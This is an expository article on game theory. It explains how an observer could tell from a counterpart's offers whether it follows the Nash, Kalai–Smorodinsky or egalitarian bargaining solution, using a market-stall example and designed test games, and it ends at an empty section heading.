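# Inferring which bargaining solution a counterpart follows from its offers and demands

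## Three solutions to a bargaining problem, and what it means to follow one

A bargaining problem arises when two parties can both gain by agreeing but can share the gain in more than one way, as when an employer and a union negotiate wages. Game theorists have proposed several rules for choosing an agreement. Each has a respectable argument for it, but in many problems they lead to different agreements. The three most common are the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the egalitarian solution.

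Suppose an observer, typically the other party in the negotiation, sees only a counterpart's offers, demands, acceptances and refusals, not its reasoning. The observer wants to know which of the three solutions the counterpart follows and how much evidence it would take to tell. No published experiment appears to have tested exactly this question with a live partner, so the answer has to come from bargaining theory, statistics, and related experiments on people and artificial agents.

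### A stall for two

A baker and a florist want a market stall. The council rents it only to pairs of traders, for 60 hours a month, and the two must decide who sells when. The baker makes a profit of 10 euros an hour and the florist 5. They split the hours but not the takings, so no money passes between them. If they cannot agree, neither gets the stall and both earn nothing from it.

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) describes situations like this by the payoffs each party can get. Here payoffs are in tens of euros, with the baker as player 1 and the florist, the counterpart, as player 2. An hour is worth 1 to the baker and one half to the florist, so the feasible set, meaning the payoff pairs (x1, x2) they can reach, contains all pairs with x1 + 2·x2 ≤ 60 and neither payoff negative. Its outer edge, the line x1 + 2·x2 = 60, is the frontier, which contains the agreements at which neither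 party can gain without the other losing. The disagreement point d = (d1, d2) is what each gets without a deal, here (0, 0). A party's best attainable payoff, a1 or a2, is the most it could get in any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. Here a1 = 60 and a2 = 30.

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one agreement for every such problem, using only the feasible set and the disagreement point. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that two physically different negotiations count as one problem if they share both, and that critics have long objected to this. If a florist wants more hours because her rent went up, that reason affects none of the three solutions unless the rent changes the payoffs.

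### Finding each solution by hand

The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over disagreement:

(x1 − d1) · (x2 − d2)

On the stall's frontier, x1 = 60 − 2·x2, so the product x1·x2 is 60·x2 − 2·x2², which peaks where 60 − 4·x2 = 0. The florist gets 15 and the baker gets 30, which corresponds to 30 hours each.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, started from different axioms and arrived at a different rule. Their solution is the frontier agreement at which both parties get the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

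(x1 − d1) / (a1 − d1) = (x2 − d2) / (a2 − d2)

If k is the fraction, the baker gets 60k and the florist gets 30k. These payoffs lie on the frontier when 60k + 2·30k = 60, so k is one half. The result is (30, 15), the same as before, and the results always match when the frontier is a single straight line from one party's best payoff to the other's.

The egalitarian solution, which goes back to Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, gives both parties equal gains over disagreement, as large as possible:

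x1 − d1 = x2 − d2

If both parties gain the same amount g, then 3g = 60 on the frontier, which gives (20, 20). The florist earns half as much per hour, so needs 40 of the 60 hours.

People easily confuse the egalitarian solution, which equalizes gains, with equal division, which equalizes final payoffs whatever the parties would get from disagreement. If the florist had a fallback worth 6 elsewhere, the egalitarian solution would move to (16, 22), a gain of 16 for each party, but equal division would stay at (20, 20).

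### The axioms as predictions

Bargaining theorists usually argue for axioms, which are properties a rule should have across problems, rather than for a particular agreement. They then prove which rule satisfies those axioms. An observer can also use each axiom to predict how a counterpart's choices will change, or stay the same, when the problem changes.

| Property | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
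|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency: the agreement lies on the frontier | yes | yes | not always |
| Symmetry: if the problem treats the parties alike, they get equal payoffs | yes | yes | yes |
| Invariance to rescaling: changing one party's payoff units leaves the actual deal unchanged | yes | yes | no |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives: losing options that nobody chose changes nothing | yes | no | yes |
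| Individual monotonicity: new options do not hurt a party if the other's best attainable payoff stays the same | no | yes | yes |
| Strong monotonicity: new options never hurt anyone | no | no | yes |

The egalitarian solution can leave hours unused. If the council caps the baker at 10 hours, equal gains stop at (10, 10), even though (10, 25) would give the florist more without taking anything from the baker. Kıbrıs therefore says the egalitarian solution satisfies only a weak form of efficiency. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) instead includes efficiency in the definition, which selects (10, 25). An observer should choose one of these definitions before interpreting demands, or a florist who demands 25 will look greedy when she is only declining to waste hours.

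Most of the dispute between Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's concerns independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the cap is set at 30 hours, the old agreement (30, 15) is still available, and the Nash solution stays there. But the baker's best attainable payoff drops from 60 to 30, the same as the florist's, so equal fractions now mean equal payoffs and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (20, 20). The florist could fairly argue that the lost options were relevant and the deal should shift her way, because the baker lost every agreement above 30 and she lost nothing of value. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, prefers the neutral name "contraction independence" for this reason, and notes that Nash himself later expressed misgivings about the axiom.

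Nash's proof still depends on the independence axiom. He first rescales both parties' payoffs so that the point with the largest product of gains becomes (1, 1). The whole feasible set then lies on or below the line x1 + x2 = 2, because if it contained a point above the line, some point between that one and (1, 1) would have a larger product. He then encloses the set in a larger symmetric one with that line as its edge. By symmetry and efficiency, the solution for the larger set must be (1, 1), and by independence it must also be the solution for the smaller set. So any counterpart whose choices satisfy efficiency, symmetry, independence and invariance to rescaling on every problem follows the Nash solution, whatever it believes about products.

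The Nash solution gives up monotonicity in return for this. If the 30-hour cap stays and the traders learn to run the stall side by side for part of the month, a new agreement worth (20, 30) becomes possible, along with mixtures of new and old. All the old options remain, and the most each trader can get is still 30. The Nash solution moves from (30, 15) to (20, 30), so the baker loses 10 even though the traders have only gained options. The other two solutions move from (20, 20) to (24, 24). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails only the stronger test. When the council lifts the cap, the florist's payoff falls from 20 back to 15, although the traders have lost no options.

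### Why only the egalitarian solution needs common units

In the theory Nash used, utility numbers summarise a person's preferences, including preferences over gambles. These numbers have no natural unit, so doubling all of one person's numbers leaves the preferences they describe unchanged. A solution that respects this must give the same deal after the doubling. The Nash solution does, because doubling one party's gains doubles the product of gains for every deal, so the same deal still has the largest product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does too, because it divides each party's gain by the largest gain that party could get, and the factor of two cancels. The equal-gains solution does not, because gains that were equal before the doubling are no longer equal after it.

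In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter nine household objects. Nash assigns each object a utility for each man and notes that the scales are arbitrary. In his solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, which gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. Nash's paper computes only this solution, but the other two can be applied to the same list. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the same swap, except that Jack keeps the knife with a probability of about 14%, for gains of roughly 11.2 and 5.3. The egalitarian solution raises that probability to 87.5%, so each man gains 6.75. Doubling Jack's arbitrary utilities leaves the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky deals unchanged, but under the egalitarian solution Jack then keeps the knife with a probability of only 20%.

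Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes this as a split at the core of bargaining theory. On one view, payoffs are numbers that can't be compared between people. On the other, they measure something concrete on a shared scale, such as willingness to pay. The egalitarian solution makes sense only on the second view. In the stall example, euros can serve as the shared scale. In other cases, an observer who suspects that a counterpart is egalitarian must also work out which scale the counterpart uses to judge whether two gains are equal.

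### What it means to follow a solution

Kıbrıs sets out two standard readings of a bargaining rule. On the positive reading, which was Nash's, the rule describes the outcome that two bargainers will reach. On the normative reading, it prescribes a good compromise, as an arbitrator might. Inference about a single counterpart needs a slightly different reading, in which the rule describes one party's behaviour. A counterpart follows a solution if, over a range of problems, it aims for the agreement that the solution picks and changes its choices when that agreement changes.

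A counterpart can meet this definition for any reason, and without knowing any theory. It could be a florist who sincerely believes in equal gains, a negotiating program that absorbed the pattern in training, or a program whose programmers wrote the product of gains into its objective. The definition requires more than one bargaining problem, because a single split of 30 hours each fits the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and a habit of halving whatever is on the table.

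A bargainer's offers may consistently fit a solution even if she doesn't hold it as a principle. Kıbrıs reports a result of Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky that when two self-interested players take turns making offers and lose something by delay, their equilibrium agreement approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient. A patient and entirely selfish florist could therefore appear to follow the Nash solution. Her motive hardly matters for predicting her next offer under the same procedure, but it matters a good deal if the procedure changes, since a selfish bargainer would adapt to the new rules and a principled one might not.

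### Demands and offers

A demand is what a party claims for itself, and an offer is what it leaves the other party. If the traders use every hour, the demand determines the offer, and vice versa. A florist who follows the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution demands 15 and offers 30. An egalitarian florist demands 20 and offers 20, so she is the tougher counterpart.

The two differ when a party names only its own share. Nash later studied such a game, in which both players simultaneously announce a payoff for themselves and receive it if the pair is feasible. If it is not, they risk ending in disagreement. A florist who announces 15 in this game may have no view about what the baker should get. To treat her demand as evidence for a solution, the observer has to assume that she means to waste nothing and then read the baker's payoff, 30, off the frontier, which requires knowing both parties'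 payoffs. An offer stated in hours also has to be converted, since the solutions pick payoffs. Acceptances and refusals give less detail, since a refusal shows only that the proposal fell short of some standard.

### Why anyone would want to know

Suppose the baker follows the Nash solution and the florist follows the egalitarian one. The baker claims 30 of the 60 hours, and the florist claims 40. Neither is bluffing or trying to cheat, and each can cite a theorem in support of their solution. Baumann (2022) makes the same point about the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, observing that cooperation can fail over different notions of fairness even when everyone's payoffs are completely transparent.

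Birkeland and Tungodden (2013), in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, worked out when such a clash makes agreement impossible. In their model, each party has a share that it considers fair and a weight that it puts on fairness relative to its own material gain. The more weight a party puts on fairness, the closer its lowest acceptable share is to the fair one. If the two fair shares add up to more than the whole and both weights are high enough, disagreement is the only feasible outcome. If the shares add up to exactly the whole, some agreement is always possible. The baker's half and the florist's two thirds add up to seven sixths, so they reach a deal only if at least one of them cares enough about the money to accept less than the share they consider fair.

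If the baker and the florist swap principles, their claims no longer conflict. The egalitarian baker claims 20 hours and the Nash-following florist claims 30, which leaves ten hours unclaimed. Birkeland and Tungodden expect pairs with such modest claims to be rare, because people tend to think the principle that favours them is the fair one. That seems right for people, but a program that got its principle from training has no obvious reason to share the bias.

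A party that can recognise which solution the other follows has more options than standing firm or walking away. Stastny and colleagues produced clashes between trained agents that followed different solutions, which they call "normative disagreement". They point out that an agent that can't recognise the other's solution may mistake a different principle for cheating and punish it.

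## When the three solutions prescribe the same agreement

An offer can help identify which solution a counterpart follows only if the candidate solutions would have led to different offers. In many bargaining problems, including some of the most natural ones to try, such as splitting a sum of money, they all lead to the same offer. An observer who doesn't check for this can study a counterpart's offers for a long time without learning which solution it follows.

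### Symmetric problems

Suppose the florist raises her prices and now earns 10 euros an hour, like the baker. The traders can reach any payoffs with x1 + x2 ≤ 60, and all three solutions give (30, 30).

The three solutions also prescribe the same agreement in every symmetric problem. A problem is symmetric if swapping the two payoffs of any feasible agreement gives another feasible agreement, and if disagreement leaves both parties with the same payoff. A symmetric solution must pick an agreement with equal payoffs, and efficiency rules out all of these except the best one, (e, e). This agreement is itself efficient. If some agreement (a, b) gave one party more than e and the other at least e, then (b, a) would also be feasible, and a fair coin toss between them would give each party an expected payoff of (a + b)/2. That is more than e, which is impossible because e is the highest payoff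 both parties can get equally. So every efficient and symmetric solution picks (e, e). The egalitarian solution does too, because the disagreement payoffs are equal, which makes (e, e) the largest equal-gain agreement.

Adding more candidate rules doesn't help either. Kıbrıs describes several less common ones, such as a rule that equalises the areas of the sets of agreements each party would prefer. Any of these rules that is efficient and symmetric also picks (e, e).

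The likelihood of an offer is the probability that the counterpart would make it if she followed a given solution. Suppose the florist sometimes rounds or miscalculates, and does so in the same way whichever solution she follows. Then each of her offers, however unusual, has the same likelihood under all three. After each offer, an observer updates the odds between two solutions by multiplying them by the ratio of the offer's likelihoods under those solutions. Here that ratio is always 1, so the odds never change. If he starts by giving each solution a probability of one third, each will still have a probability of one third after a hundred months.

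All three solutions work from gains over disagreement, so they agree whenever the possible gains are symmetric, even if the total payoffs are not. Most simple divisions of money meet this condition. Nash observed that when the parties can pay each other and value money roughly in proportion to its amount, the possible gains form a right triangle with two equal sides, and both parties make the same profit. If the traders had 60 to share in cash and the florist had a fallback worth 6, all three solutions would give the baker 27 and the florist 33. Equal division would give each trader 30, so offers in this game can reveal that a counterpart ignores fallbacks, but not which of the three solutions it follows.

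### Straight frontiers

Different solutions can prescribe the same agreement even when the parties are unequal. In the original stall problem, the baker earned twice as much per hour as the florist, but the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both gave (30, 15).

Suppose the frontier, measured in gains, is a straight line from (m1, 0) to (0, m2), where m1 = a1 − d1 and m2 = a2 − d2 are the parties' best attainable gains. Dividing each party's gains by their own maximum turns it into the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which is symmetric, so the agreement there must be (1/2, 1/2). Both solutions are invariant to rescaling, so in the original units they both give (m1/2, m2/2). Changing the hourly profits changes the line's slope, but both solutions still prescribe the same agreement.

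Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, notes that every efficient, symmetric and rescaling-invariant solution picks this midpoint. Anbarci (1998), in *Simple Charaterization of the Nash and Kalai/Smorodinsky Solutions*, treats the midpoint property as an axiom that can replace those three properties in deriving the Nash solution.

Even on a straight frontier, the egalitarian solution can prescribe a different agreement from the other two. Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, recalls negotiating for a small company with a partner 2,000 times its size over how to share $5 million in savings. The partner asked for $4 million, arguing that money mattered less to it and this split would give both sides roughly the same gain in utility. Nalebuff's side replied that the partner should give up $4 million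 instead, since it would hardly notice. If each side's utility is proportional to money, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give each side $2.5 million. The egalitarian solution does too if gains are measured in dollars, but if they are measured in utility, it matches the partner's demand. The partner may have chosen its argument only because it justified the largest share.

The straight line has to run all the way to the points where one party gains nothing. In another of Nalebuff's examples, Abe and Bea share a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, but Abe is full after two thirds. If each person's payoff is the fraction of their appetite that they satisfy, the frontier is straight but stops where Abe is full and Bea still has a third of the serving. The Nash solution gives each half the serving. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which Nalebuff doesn't compute for this example,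 gives Bea 60% of the serving and Abe 40%, so that each satisfies 60% of their appetite.

### The general conditions

For problems of other shapes, an observer can check each pair of solutions separately.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions agree when m1 = m2, whatever the shape of the frontier between its ends. This was the case when the council capped the baker at 30 hours.

The Nash and egalitarian solutions agree when the frontier has a supporting line of slope −1 at the equal-gain point, which is a line that touches the feasible set there and has the whole set on or below it. No agreement then has a larger total gain. No agreement has a larger product of gains either, because for a given total the product is largest when the gains are equal. The condition is also necessary, because mixing in any agreement with a larger total would raise the product, as in Nash's proof.

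The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions agree when the feasible set has a supporting line of slope −m2/m1 at the Kalai–Smorodinsky point. Dividing each party's gains by its maximum, m1 or m2, reduces this to the previous condition, because the Kalai–Smorodinsky point becomes the equal-gain point and the slope becomes −1. *Coincidence of two solutions to Nash's bargaining problem* (Stambaugh, 2017) gives a complete account of when the two solutions agree.

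Kıbrıs gives an example that shows several of these patterns. The European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on European imports. The candidate wants a high tariff and the Union wants a low one, and both get a payoff of zero if talks fail. The rows differ only in their payoff functions.

| Union's payoff | Candidate's payoff | Nash tariff | Kalai–Smorodinsky tariff | Egalitarian tariff |
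|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − t | t | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| √(1 − t) | √t | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2(1 − t) | t | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 − t | √t | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The first two rows are symmetric, although the frontier is curved in the second. In the third, the frontier is straight but the best attainable gains are 2 and 1. In the fourth, both best gains are 1 but the frontier is asymmetric, so the Nash solution differs from the other two, which coincide.

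The table has no case in which the Nash and egalitarian solutions agree and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution differs, but a small change to the stall produces one. If both traders earn 10 euros an hour and the council caps the baker at 40 hours, the line x1 + x2 = 60 still has slope −1 at (30, 30), so the Nash and egalitarian solutions stay there. The best attainable gains are now 40 and 60, which moves the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to (24, 36).

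Now suppose also that the florist has only enough regular customers for 35 hours and earns 2 euros an hour after that. Her best attainable payoff falls from 60 to 40, the same as the baker's, and all three solutions again give (30, 30). The problem is not symmetric, because (40, 20) is feasible but (20, 40) is not. An observer who chose this game because the traders' circumstances looked different would still learn nothing from the agreement about which solution a trader follows.

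At a corner of the frontier, a range of slopes qualifies. In the original stall problem, suppose the traders could reach (40, 20) by working side by side, while their best payoffs stayed at 60 and 30. The frontier would then bend at (40, 20), where each trader gets two thirds of their best payoff, and both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would move to that corner. The egalitarian solution would move to (24, 24).

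Solutions can also be so close that ordinary errors hide the difference between them. A fourth rule, the utilitarian solution, maximises the sum of payoffs and helps identify such cases. *The Nash bargaining solution* (Rachmilevitch, 2023) explains that the Nash agreement between two parties always lies between the utilitarian and egalitarian ones on the frontier. If those two are close, the Nash and egalitarian agreements must be at least as close. *Egalitarian–utilitarian bounds in Nash's bargaining problem* (Rachmilevitch, 2015) reports a similar result by Cao, that the Nash agreement lies between the Kalai–Smorodinsky one and the one that maximises the sum of the parties' gains after dividing each gain by its maximum. An observer can therefore rule out some games as uninformative without computing the Nash solution.

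### Why the parties need a coin

The symmetry proof relied on a coin toss. In Nash's theory the parties can agree on a lottery, which each party values at the average payoff it would get from it. In Kıbrıs's example, a couple who can't decide between the park and the movies could toss a coin or choose based on Sunday's weather. Parties who meet repeatedly can get much the same effect by taking turns.

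Game theorists often study this kind of conflict with a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. In the symmetric version that Stastny and colleagues use, the payoffs are (3, 2) at one concert, (2, 3) at the other, and zero for both if they go separately. If the players toss a fair coin to choose the concert, each has an expected payoff of 2.5. Stastny and colleagues point out that every impartial welfare function, meaning one that ignores which player is which, selects the coin toss.

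Without a coin there is no efficient agreement with equal payoffs. Xu and Yoshihara (2020), in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, survey what happens to the solutions when lotteries are unavailable. Several agreements can maximise the product of gains, as both concerts do here with a product of 6. The usual definitions of the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions can fail when there are only finitely many outcomes. Xu and Yoshihara also note that Nash's symmetry axiom combines two requirements, anonymity and equal payoffs, and that in such games one can be met without the other. Anonymity means that if (3, 2) is acceptable then (2, 3) is too. Accepting both concerts satisfies anonymity, even though neither concert gives equal payoffs.

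If a counterpart in this game holds out for her favourite concert, she shows only which of two mirror-image outcomes she prefers, and the observer can't infer her bargaining solution from that. If she proposes a coin toss and wins it, the observer should count the proposal as her offer and ignore her resulting payoff of 3.

### Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky

Stastny and colleagues also use an asymmetric version, in which the two concerts pay (4, 1) and (2, 2). If the players go to the first concert with probability p and the second otherwise, their expected payoffs are

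(2 + 2p, 2 − p)

The product of the two payoffs, 2 + 2p and 2 − p, is 4 + 2p − 2p², which is largest at p = 1/2. The Nash solution is therefore a fair coin toss, with payoffs of (3, 1.5). The egalitarian solution makes the payoffs equal, so p = 0 and the payoffs are (2, 2). The utilitarian solution maximises the sum, 4 + p, so p = 1 and the payoffs are (4, 1).

Stastny and colleagues give these three outcomes but not the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, which can be calculated from that solution's definition. The best attainable gains are 4 and 2, so the solution needs (2 + 2p)/4 = (2 − p)/2. This again gives p = 1/2 and (3, 1.5), and each player gets three quarters of their best gain. The frontier ends well before the points where one player gains nothing, so the straight-frontier result doesn't apply. The two solutions agree here because the frontier's slope is −1/2, which equals −m2/m1.

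So if the players can flip a coin, a counterpart's demand in this game can show whether she follows the egalitarian solution, but it can't distinguish Nash from Kalai–Smorodinsky. As player 2, she demands 2 if she follows the egalitarian solution and 1.5 if she follows either of the others.

If the players can't toss a coin to choose between the concerts, even that evidence becomes weaker. The product of gains is 4 at both concerts, so the Nash solution doesn't favor either one, and a player 2 who insists on (2, 2) may be following either the Nash or the egalitarian solution. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is undefined because neither concert gives both players the same fraction of their best gains. One gives player 1 all of their best gain and player 2 half, and the other does the reverse.

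If no outcome satisfies the definition exactly, an observer could pick the one that comes closest, but the choice depends on how he measures closeness. The formula that Stastny and colleagues list takes the distance between the ratio of the players' gains, player 1's over player 2's, and the ratio of their best gains. That distance is 2 for (4, 1) and 1 for (2, 2), so (2, 2) is closer. If player 2's gains go on top instead, the distances are 1/4 and 1/2, so (4, 1) is closer. If the players can toss a coin between the two outcomes, they can reach expected gains of (3, 1.5), where the distance is zero either way. If they can't, a program using this formula could count the same demand for or against the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, depending only on which player it numbered first.

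## Which asymmetric games separate which solutions

To infer which solution a counterpart follows from its offers, an observer has to choose a bargaining problem in which the solutions prescribe different agreements. Small changes to the market stall example are enough. If one trader starts earning less per hour, only the egalitarian solution changes the division of hours. If the council limits one trader's hours, the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement can change even though neither trader would have proposed the agreements that the limit rules out.

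### Five games

Three solutions can agree or differ in five patterns. All three can agree, all three can differ, or any one can differ from the other two. Each of five versions of the stall produces a different pattern. In every version, both traders get nothing if they don't reach a deal.

| Game | Feasible agreements | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
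| 1 | x1 + x2 ≤ 60 | (30, 30) | (30, 30) | (30, 30) | nothing |
| 2 | x1 + 2·x2 ≤ 60 | (30, 15) | (30, 15) | (20, 20) | egalitarian |
| 3 | Game 1 with x2 ≤ 30 | (30, 30) | (40, 20) | (30, 30) | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
| 4 | Game 2 with x2 ≤ 20 | (30, 15) | (36, 12) | (20, 20) | all three |
| 5 | Game 2 with x1 ≤ 30 | (30, 15) | (20, 20) | (20, 20) | Nash |

In each pair, the first number is what a follower of the solution demands as player 1, the baker, and the second is what a follower demands as player 2, the florist. Both traders earn 10 euros an hour in Games 1 and 3, and the florist earns 5 in the others. The council limits the florist to 30 hours in Game 3 and 40 in Game 4, and the baker to 30 in Game 5.

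Game 3 removes some agreements from Game 1 but keeps (30, 30). That agreement had the largest product of gains in Game 1, so it still has the largest product among those that remain, and the Nash solution stays there. The egalitarian solution also stays at (30, 30), because the traders still can't both get more than 30. But the best attainable payoffs are now 60 and 30, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires x1 = 2·x2. On the frontier, 3·x2 = 60, which gives (40, 20).

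In Game 4, the Nash and egalitarian agreements from Game 2 are both still available, though the egalitarian one only barely. The best attainable payoffs are 60 and 20, so x1 = 3·x2 at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Substituting this into the equation for the frontier gives 5·x2 = 60, so the solution is (36, 12).

### Changing the exchange rate

Game 2 is the same as Game 1 except that each of the florist's hours earns half as much. Of the three solutions, only the egalitarian one divides the hours differently than in Game 1, because it isn't invariant to rescaling one player's payoffs.

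Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-Person Bargaining*, had pairs of students divide 60 poker chips, which were worth 2 cents each to one player and 1 cent each to the other. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give each player 30 chips, worth 60 cents and 30 cents. The egalitarian solution gives them 20 and 40 chips, worth 40 cents to each. In all ten pairs, each player took 40 cents.

A florist who demands 20 in Game 2 may be following a weighted Nash solution rather than the egalitarian one. Kıbrıs describes such weighted solutions for parties with unequal bargaining power. If the florist has twice the baker's weight, the solution maximises x1·x2² instead of x1·x2, which also gives (20, 20) in Game 2. In Game 1, the same florist would demand 40, while an egalitarian would demand 30.

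This makes Game 1 a useful control, even though it can't separate the three solutions. If a counterpart demands more than 30 in Game 1, she wants more than any symmetric and efficient solution would give her, and the observer can allow for that when interpreting her demands in the other games.

### Removing agreements that nobody would choose

Game 3 removes every agreement that gives the florist more than 30. None of the three solutions picked any of these agreements in Game 1, so a solution that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives doesn't change. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates that axiom and changes because the limit halves the florist's highest attainable payoff.

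The limit separates the solutions best when it is as tight as possible without ruling out the original agreement. Nydegger and Owen also had pairs divide a dollar, and told some of them that one player could receive at most 60 cents. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution then gives that player 37.5 cents and the other player 62.5. A limit of 50 cents would have moved this solution further from an equal split, to about 33 and 67 cents, while still allowing the players to divide the dollar equally. In the experiment, every pair divided it equally, with or without the limit.

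In Game 3, which uses the tightest limit, the florist demands 30 under the Nash solution and 20 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The difference is one third of her best attainable payoff, the largest fraction possible in any game where the parties can use lotteries.

To see why, divide each party's gains by their best attainable gain, so that both scales run from 0 to 1. Let the Nash solution give the parties a and b, with b the larger. As Navarro and Veszteg (2020) note in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, the Nash solution always gives each party at least half of their best, so a is at least 1/2. The parties can also mix (a, b) with the agreement (1, 0). One such mixture gives both of them b/(1 − a + b), so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them at least this much. The party who gets b under the Nash solution therefore loses at most

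b − b/(1 − a + b) = b·(b − a)/(1 − a + b)

by switching to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. This is largest when a = 1/2 and b = 1, where it equals 1/3. The other party's payoff never changes by more than that.

One weakness of Game 3 as a test is that 30 is also the most the florist can get. If she demands it, she may be following the Nash solution, following the egalitarian solution or asking for everything. The same problem affects an egalitarian florist in Game 4, who demands her maximum of 20, and a baker who follows the Nash solution in Game 5. Limiting the observer's hours instead of the counterpart's solves this. As player 1 in Game 3, a counterpart demands 30 under the Nash and egalitarian solutions and 40 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which is still a ten-hour difference, while a greedy one demands 60.

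The other weakness is that (30, 30) both pays the players equally and maximises their total earnings, so people may settle on it whatever else is available. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining*, call Nydegger and Owen's test of independence relatively weak because an equal split of the dollar has the same two properties. Comparing Game 2 with Game 4 avoids this problem, because no agreement in either game has both. The florist's limit again removes only agreements that none of the solutions picked. If she demands 15 in Game 2 and 12 in Game 4, she has responded to the loss of those agreements, and of the three solutions only Kalai–Smorodinsky predicts this.

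Taxing one player's high earnings can separate the solutions in the same way as limiting them. In one of Navarro and Veszteg's games, two players divide 150 imaginary hens, each worth the same to both players, and each player gets 30 hens if they disagree. One player pays a 66% tax on earnings beyond those from 75 hens. The Nash and egalitarian solutions still give 75 hens each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the taxed player 66 and the other player 84. A strict limit of 75 hens would have moved the Kalai–Smorodinsky division further, to 60 and 90, but under the tax both players still gain from every extra hen. This avoids the dispute over whether an egalitarian would waste what the limited player can't use.

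### Combining the two changes

When the exchange rate is unequal, it matters which trader the council limits. In Game 2, the florist gets 15 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and 20 under the egalitarian solution. Limiting the baker's hours moves the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement in the florist's favour, towards the egalitarian one. At a limit of 30 hours, the traders' best attainable payoffs are equal and the two agreements are the same, so only the Nash solution gives a different agreement in Game 5. It differs from the egalitarian solution there because it does not depend on the exchange rate, and from the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution because it does not depend on the limit.

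Limiting the florist's hours has the opposite effect, moving the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement away from the egalitarian one and past the Nash agreement. All three solutions differ in Game 4, where the florist claims 24 hours under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, 30 under the Nash solution and 40 under the egalitarian one.

The first two solutions differ by only six hours, and a more unequal exchange rate separates them further. Suppose the florist earns only 2 euros an hour and the council limits the baker to 30 hours. The frontier is now x1 + 5·x2 = 60, and the highest attainable payoffs are 30 for the baker and 12 for the florist. The three solutions give (30, 6), (20, 8) and (10, 10), in the order of the table. The florist claims 30, 40 or 50 hours respectively, so any two solutions differ by at least ten hours.

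An observer can also separate all three solutions by combining two simpler games. A florist who follows the Nash solution demands 15 in Game 2 and 30 in Game 3. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution she demands 15 and 20, and under the egalitarian solution 20 and 30. In each game, the agreements being separated differ by ten hours. This method requires an extra negotiation, and it works only if the florist follows the same solution in both games.

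Experimenters have also designed frontiers with several bends to separate more solutions at once. *Focal Points and Bargaining* (Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues, 1993) used a single game intended to separate four. Its frontier has corners at the following agreements, where payoffs are lottery tickets and the players' best attainable payoffs are 10 and 5.

| Solution | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
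| Egalitarian | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| Nash | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| Utilitarian | 9.9 | 2.1 |

Placing each solution at a corner makes its agreement easy to recognise, but four agreements on one frontier are close together. Player 2's demands under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions differ by only half a ticket, a tenth of that player's best payoff. Binmore and colleagues wrote that they had difficulty adapting their design to separate these two adequately.

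### Rivals outside the three

A counterpart may follow some other rule, and several rules would pass for one of the three solutions in these games.

The utilitarian solution, which maximises the sum of payoffs, gives (60, 0) in Games 2 and 4, because the baker earns more in every hour. In Game 5, the baker works his 30 hours and the florist takes the rest, for payoffs of (30, 15), the same as under the Nash solution. In Games 1 and 3, every agreement on the frontier totals 60, so the utilitarian solution rules out only inefficient agreements.

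None of the five games can separate equal division from the egalitarian solution, because both traders' disagreement payoffs are zero, which makes equal gains the same as equal payoffs. The games can't separate a related rule, deal-me-out, from these two either. As Navarro and Veszteg define it, deal-me-out follows equal division unless this would leave someone with less than their disagreement payoff. In that case, that person gets their disagreement payoff and the other party keeps the rest.

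A trader who ignores payoffs and always takes half the hours matches the Nash solution in all five games. An observer who used only these games could therefore mistake this crude habit for a consistent application of Nash's axioms.

A counterpart may also follow a less familiar rule. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) describes a family of solutions that bridges the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, so a florist who demands 25 in Game 3 might be following an intermediate rule rather than making an error. *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* also covers the equal-loss solution, under which both parties fall short of their best attainable payoffs by the same amount. None of the three solutions gives the equal-loss payoffs of (40, 10) in Game 2 or (45, 15) in Game 3.

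### Moving the disagreement point

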